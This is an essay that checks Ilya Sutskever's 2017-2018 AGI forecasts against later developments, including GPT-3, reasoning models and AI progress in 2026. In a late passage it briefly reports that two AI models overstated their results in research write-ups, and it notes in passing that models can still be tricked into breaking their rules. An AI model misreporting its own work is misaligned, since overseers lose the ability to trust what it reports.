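After the MIT lecture, a questioner called the state of language generation "pretty abysmal" and asked which research looked most promising. Sutskever agreed that it was "far from great" but said that simply training bigger, deeper versions of existing models would "go surprisingly far". He imagined a language model with a thousand layers, all using the same weights. He said the computing power for it did not exist yet, but he thought it would very soon.

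This was his most accurate technical prediction of the year. OpenAI's first GPT model, released that June, had about 100 million weights. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion and GPT-3 in May 2020 with 175 billion. The training text also grew, from 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 to 570 for GPT-3, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). GPT-3's design was almost the same as GPT-2's. Sutskever was wrong about the models' shape, since GPT-3 had 96 layers, each with its own weights, and gained much of its size from wider layers.

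Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 without training it separately for each task. They described the task in the model's input, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and let it continue the text. The examples helped, for instance, on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. The passage alone doesn't indicate that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence. When the input also included several passages with the last word filled in, GPT-3 followed the pattern, and its accuracy rose from 76 to 86 per cent.

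| Test | GPT-3 with examples | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| SuperGLUE (eight language tasks) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 32.6 | 45.6 |

Specialised systems still scored higher than GPT-3 on most tests. On one SuperGLUE task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. A software bug had also left some test questions in the training data, though Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference to most scores. More important for AGI, a single network had attempted all of these tasks, which none of the systems Sutskever showed in 2018 could have done.

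Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and found that the larger ones also gained more from being shown examples. The largest, GPT-3, could reliably add two-digit numbers, while the second largest was much worse at arithmetic. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-2 had mostly lacked the ability to learn from a few examples.

Brown and colleagues called this ability meta-learning, and it closely matches what Sutskever had described under that name at MIT. He had expected researchers to train models for it on collections of tasks, but GPT-3 acquired it by predicting text, because web pages contain many lists, translations, and questions with answers. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. Recognising tasks would be less impressive, but with so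 much training text it would still cover many useful ones.

### Why self-play got more attention

Someone who heard only the talks would have expected AGI to come from self-play. Sutskever spent much of the MIT lecture on it and discussed scaling up language models only in answer to a question. Synced's list of achievements from the November talk included translation and games but no general language model. Brockman's written testimony mentioned OpenAI's new language model only in half a sentence, in brackets.

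Self-play turns compute into data, as Sutskever said, but only data about the game, so a champion-level Dota agent learns nothing about contracts or medicine. Language models largely avoided what he had called the biggest open question, how to direct such agents to useful tasks, because people had already written about most of the tasks they care about and a user can specify a new one by typing it. His broader claim, that existing methods would go much further with more compute, did not depend on self-play and has held up well.

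### The return of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning came back in two forms, and Sutskever had discussed the basis of both at MIT. He described work by OpenAI's safety team in which a person watches pairs of short clips and clicks on the better one in each pair. A network learns from the clicks to predict what the person prefers, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to score well on that prediction. A simulated leg learned to do a backflip from about 500 clicks. OpenAI later applied the method to written answers and used it to train ChatGPT.

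The other form produced the reasoning models that have appeared since late 2024. Developers give a language model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks with tests. The model writes many attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely, which is the same trial and error that Sutskever had described to the students. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published a version of this method in January 2025 with its R1 model.

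Sutskever had also told his audiences why reinforcement learning often fails. A system that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from, so it can't improve on a problem that is too hard for it to solve even by chance. OpenAI got round this in Dota 2 by rewarding small successes. A language model trained on much of the web already solves some hard problems by chance, which gives reinforcement learning successful attempts to reward. This helps explain why the method achieved so much more after language models had improved than it could have done alone in 2018.

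### The gaps he named

In his answer on language, Sutskever also said that scaling would not be enough. It seemed "patently wrong" to him that developers train a model and then freeze it, since training is the part that can learn anything. He expected models to improve further if they could train, and do more inference, while in use.

He was right about inference. GPT-3 passed each new word through the same 96 layers however hard the question was. A reasoning model can write out thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, so it spends more computation on harder problems. This has also narrowed the gap in reasoning that he acknowledged in November, at least where answers can be checked, as GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score shows.

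Developers still generally fix a model's weights before release, and the model takes in new information through its input or through notes it can look up later. A model can learn more this way than Sutskever's answer suggested, because he did not mention how much a frozen network could learn from examples in its input. But the weights do not change as a result, so the model has to reread its notes each time it needs them. Sutskever had compared the problem to leaving school for a job, where much of what you need to know is new and you have to keep learning.

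Another of the November gaps, robustness, has been harder to close. When OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five, 29 of the 3,193 teams found ways to beat it, some of them more than once. Language models have a similar weakness on a much larger scale. They handle most ordinary requests well, but people trying to trick them can still find wording that makes them break their rules.

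## Expert opinion and dated forecasts, checked against results

Sutskever put no date on AGI in November 2018. Other researchers were publishing dated forecasts around that time, and he had made some in a private email the year before. Many of those dates have passed.

### Reception and rival forecasts

Synced reported that many AI experts thought existing technology could not produce AGI. It named one sceptic, Gary Marcus, who had argued in papers and blog posts that deep learning was "simply one tool among many" and unlikely to lead to AGI on its own. Marcus thought progress would come from understanding the human mind. Synced took his views from earlier writing, so he was not replying to the talk. Nobody has yet built AGI, so Marcus could still be right.

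Surveys are a better guide to how unusual Sutskever's view was, and one from 2016 suggests that calling near-term AGI a "serious possibility" was not a fringe opinion. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports the survey, which asked 352 machine-learning researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance within nine years, by 2025, and a 50 per cent chance within 45. "Every task" is a much higher standard than the charter's "most economically valuable work", so the same researchers should have given AGI in OpenAI's sense at least a 10 per cent chance by 2025.

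The answers were not very consistent, though. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines doing every job, the 50 per cent date moved to more than 120 years away, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The researchers also misjudged skills in both directions. They thought AI would need more than 40 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, but it was solving famous mathematical problems within ten. Their forecast of about six years for folding laundry as well as a shop assistant was too optimistic. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still used laundry as an example of a skill that developers have to visit a thousand homes to teach a robot.

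*Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews by the futurist Martin Ford, came out in the same month as Sutskever's talk. Ford asked 23 prominent people in AI for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50 per cent chance of existing. Eighteen answered, and their average was 2099. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the latest, 2200. The other sixteen answered anonymously.

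Brooks had also published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, which he scores every January. He expected a "next big thing" beyond deep learning to arrive between 2023 and 2027, and later decided that ChatGPT and its relatives fit that prediction. His timing was good, but language models are deep learning, so the result favours Sutskever on the method. Brooks did better on robots. He said dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and in his January 2026 scorecard he predicted the hands in practical use would still be far worse than human ones in 2036.

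### The email of July 2017

On 12 July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an email titled "The business of building AGI". OpenAI (2024) published it during a legal fight with Musk.

Sutskever argued that hardware limits which AI breakthroughs are possible, much as a particle accelerator that is too small limits physics. He wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If experiments take longer, researchers can't keep everything in their heads, and if they take less time, researchers use a bigger model. He admitted that several key ideas were missing, including how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another and how it could adapt to unfamiliar situations. But he thought history showed that researchers with enough hardware would find the right algorithms. That history covers only already-solved problems, so it can't show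 that hardware was all the unsolved ones lacked.

The email is weak evidence of what he meant by "near-term" in November 2018. He wrote it privately 16 months earlier, as part of a request for money to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. But it does show what he was willing to predict when he gave dates.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome at that date | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
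| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Wrong: OpenAI's robot hand had solved a full scramble in 2 of 10 trials | Not yet |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Wrong | 2026 |
| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | Wrong | 2025 at the earliest |
| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | Partly right: GPT-3 was fluent but unreliable | 2022, with ChatGPT |
| No machine passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Right | A machine passed in 2025 |
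| Deep-learning hardware gets 10 times faster every year | 2021 to 2022 | Wrong: about 8 times faster in five years | Not reached |
| Overnight experiments big enough for a chance of AGI | July 2021 at the earliest | Impossible to score, since nobody knows how much compute AGI needs | Unknown |
| Researchers find the algorithm for AGI | 2023 to 2025 | Wrong | Not yet |

His forecast about conversation was the most accurate. In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Jones and Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), gave judges five minutes with both. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. The result depended partly on this role-playing, since GPT-4.5 did much worse without those instructions.

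The programming milestone came roughly five years later than forecast. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at that year's ICPC, while the best human team solved 11. One contest doesn't establish that AI wins consistently, so the table includes the qualifier "at the earliest".

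Sutskever's prediction about mathematics came true about six years late, after nine years instead of three. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Sutskever had predicted a proof rather than a disproof, but the result settled an 80-year-old question, so the table counts it. The researchers in the 2016 survey gave a date more than thirty years too late, though they were asked a harder question, about machines that prove such theorems routinely.

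His hardware forecast failed by the widest margin. Growth of ten times a year for five years is 100,000-fold, the figure he also gave in the documentary interviews. NVIDIA's leading chip of 2017, the V100, could do about 125 trillion operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. Its 2022 successor, the H100, could do just under 1,000 trillion. Buying more chips did not make up the difference. The AGI forecast depended on this hardware, so it should have looked doubtful by 2020. Sutskever had also written that there was reason to believe AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. A single laboratory can now spend several times that on computing in a year, though much of it goes on serving customers.

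The emails also contain some very short-range predictions, and the least accurate were about the physical world and robustness. In June 2017 he promised that OpenAI would master one-on-one Dota 2 in a month, but it took two. He promised that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or roll a pair of balls, but OpenAI's hand solved its first cubes 28 months later. In July he wrote that by the end of August OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network), which nobody has done yet.

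### What Sutskever has said since 2023

When Patel interviewed him in 2023, Sutskever would not say how many years away AGI was. One of his reasons was that optimists who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take, and his own email is a good example. He compared language models to Tesla's self-driving cars, which seemed able to do everything but were still far from reliable. He did not expect AI to have had little economic effect by 2030, but said that if it did, unreliability would be the most likely cause.

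He made a more successful prediction in the same interview. Patel said the models seemed bad at multi-step reasoning. Sutskever replied that they were bad at it only when they could not "think out loud", and that better models and special training would greatly improve their reasoning. The reasoning models that appeared the following year work this way. He also thought the current approach would go very far, but probably would not be quite the form AGI took.

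In December 2024, he told the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that pre-training as developers knew it would end, because computers keep improving but there is only one internet to supply the text. He also recalled an old argument for deep learning. Neurons are slow, so the brain has time for only about ten sequential steps in a tenth of a second, and a ten-layer network should therefore be able to do anything a person can do that quickly. This is close to what he told the MIT students about a 50-layer network. The argument assumes that an artificial neuron does about as much computation as a biological one, which is doubtful because a biological neuron may do far more.

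His longest recent statement is the November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and said that research was now the bottleneck again. He thought a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He was most troubled that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". They did well on hard tests, yet a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one and then, when told about it, bring back the first.

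He explained this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that today's models resemble the first. He thought a head start from evolution might explain why people see and move so well, but hardly why they learn mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. He concluded that people have a better way of learning, and that there is probably some way to build it into a machine. He said one possible obstacle is that neurons compute more than researchers think. He had ideas about the solution but would not discuss them, so outsiders cannot judge them.

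The same gap appears in robotics. Sutskever said robots could become dexterous with enough practice in simulation, but that training one in the real world to learn a new skill as fast as a person does seemed "very out of reach". Eight years earlier, he had predicted that the whole field would take three years.

Patel asked when a system would exist that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman. Sutskever said "I think like 5 to 20" years, which means between 2030 and 2045. This is the clearest range he has given in public, but it is for something different from AGI as OpenAI defines it. By this time he disliked the term. In 2023 he had told Patel that an average college undergraduate is an AGI, but in 2025 he said that a human being is not one, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn what they need as they go. He now imagined something like a very bright 15-year-old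 who knows little but can learn any job. Such a system would fail the charter's test when it started work but might pass it a few years later.

Many people took the interview to mean that scaling was finished, but Sutskever corrected this on X within days (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025). He wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

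Sutskever had been saying that AI lacked key ideas since at least February 2016, when he told Musk in an email that large clusters mattered less than the people who produce such ideas. In 2017 he thought that enough hardware would lead to those ideas within a few years. By 2025 the hardware existed, and he complained that there were more companies than ideas.

He is now trying to supply some himself at Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company he co-founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would help it increase its compute about tenfold. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) quotes him as saying that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". SSI had released no notable model or paper by then. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil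 revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that an investor expected a first model within days. Unnamed experts told Globes that the model could update its weights while reading. That would address the frozen training that Sutskever had called "patently wrong" at MIT. Sutskever did not comment, and the rumour is very weak evidence.

### Late 2026 against OpenAI's definition

OpenAI announced the beginning of the "AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Brockman, now the company's president, called the model a "generational leap". Neither phrase means that the model meets the charter's definition of AGI.

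The best models meet part of it. Working as agents, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. They have progressed even faster in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models are merely well trained for tests, because nobody could have trained them on answers that nobody knew. They count less against Sutskever's main complaint, which was about how much training a model needs to become good at something.

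Computers can check proofs and run programs, but much paid work has no such test. AI research is a useful case, since models know the field well and the laboratories badly want to automate it. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

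Physical work is a larger gap. The charter's definition does not exclude cooking, building or nursing, and no robot can yet learn these jobs the way people do. AI in late 2026 therefore falls short of OpenAI's definition, though by much less than in 2018.

Experts still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) said 2047. Requiring "every" occupation is a stricter test than the charter's "most". The panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results.

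Those results changed Patel's mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. In *AI #195* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that AI able to do all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not.
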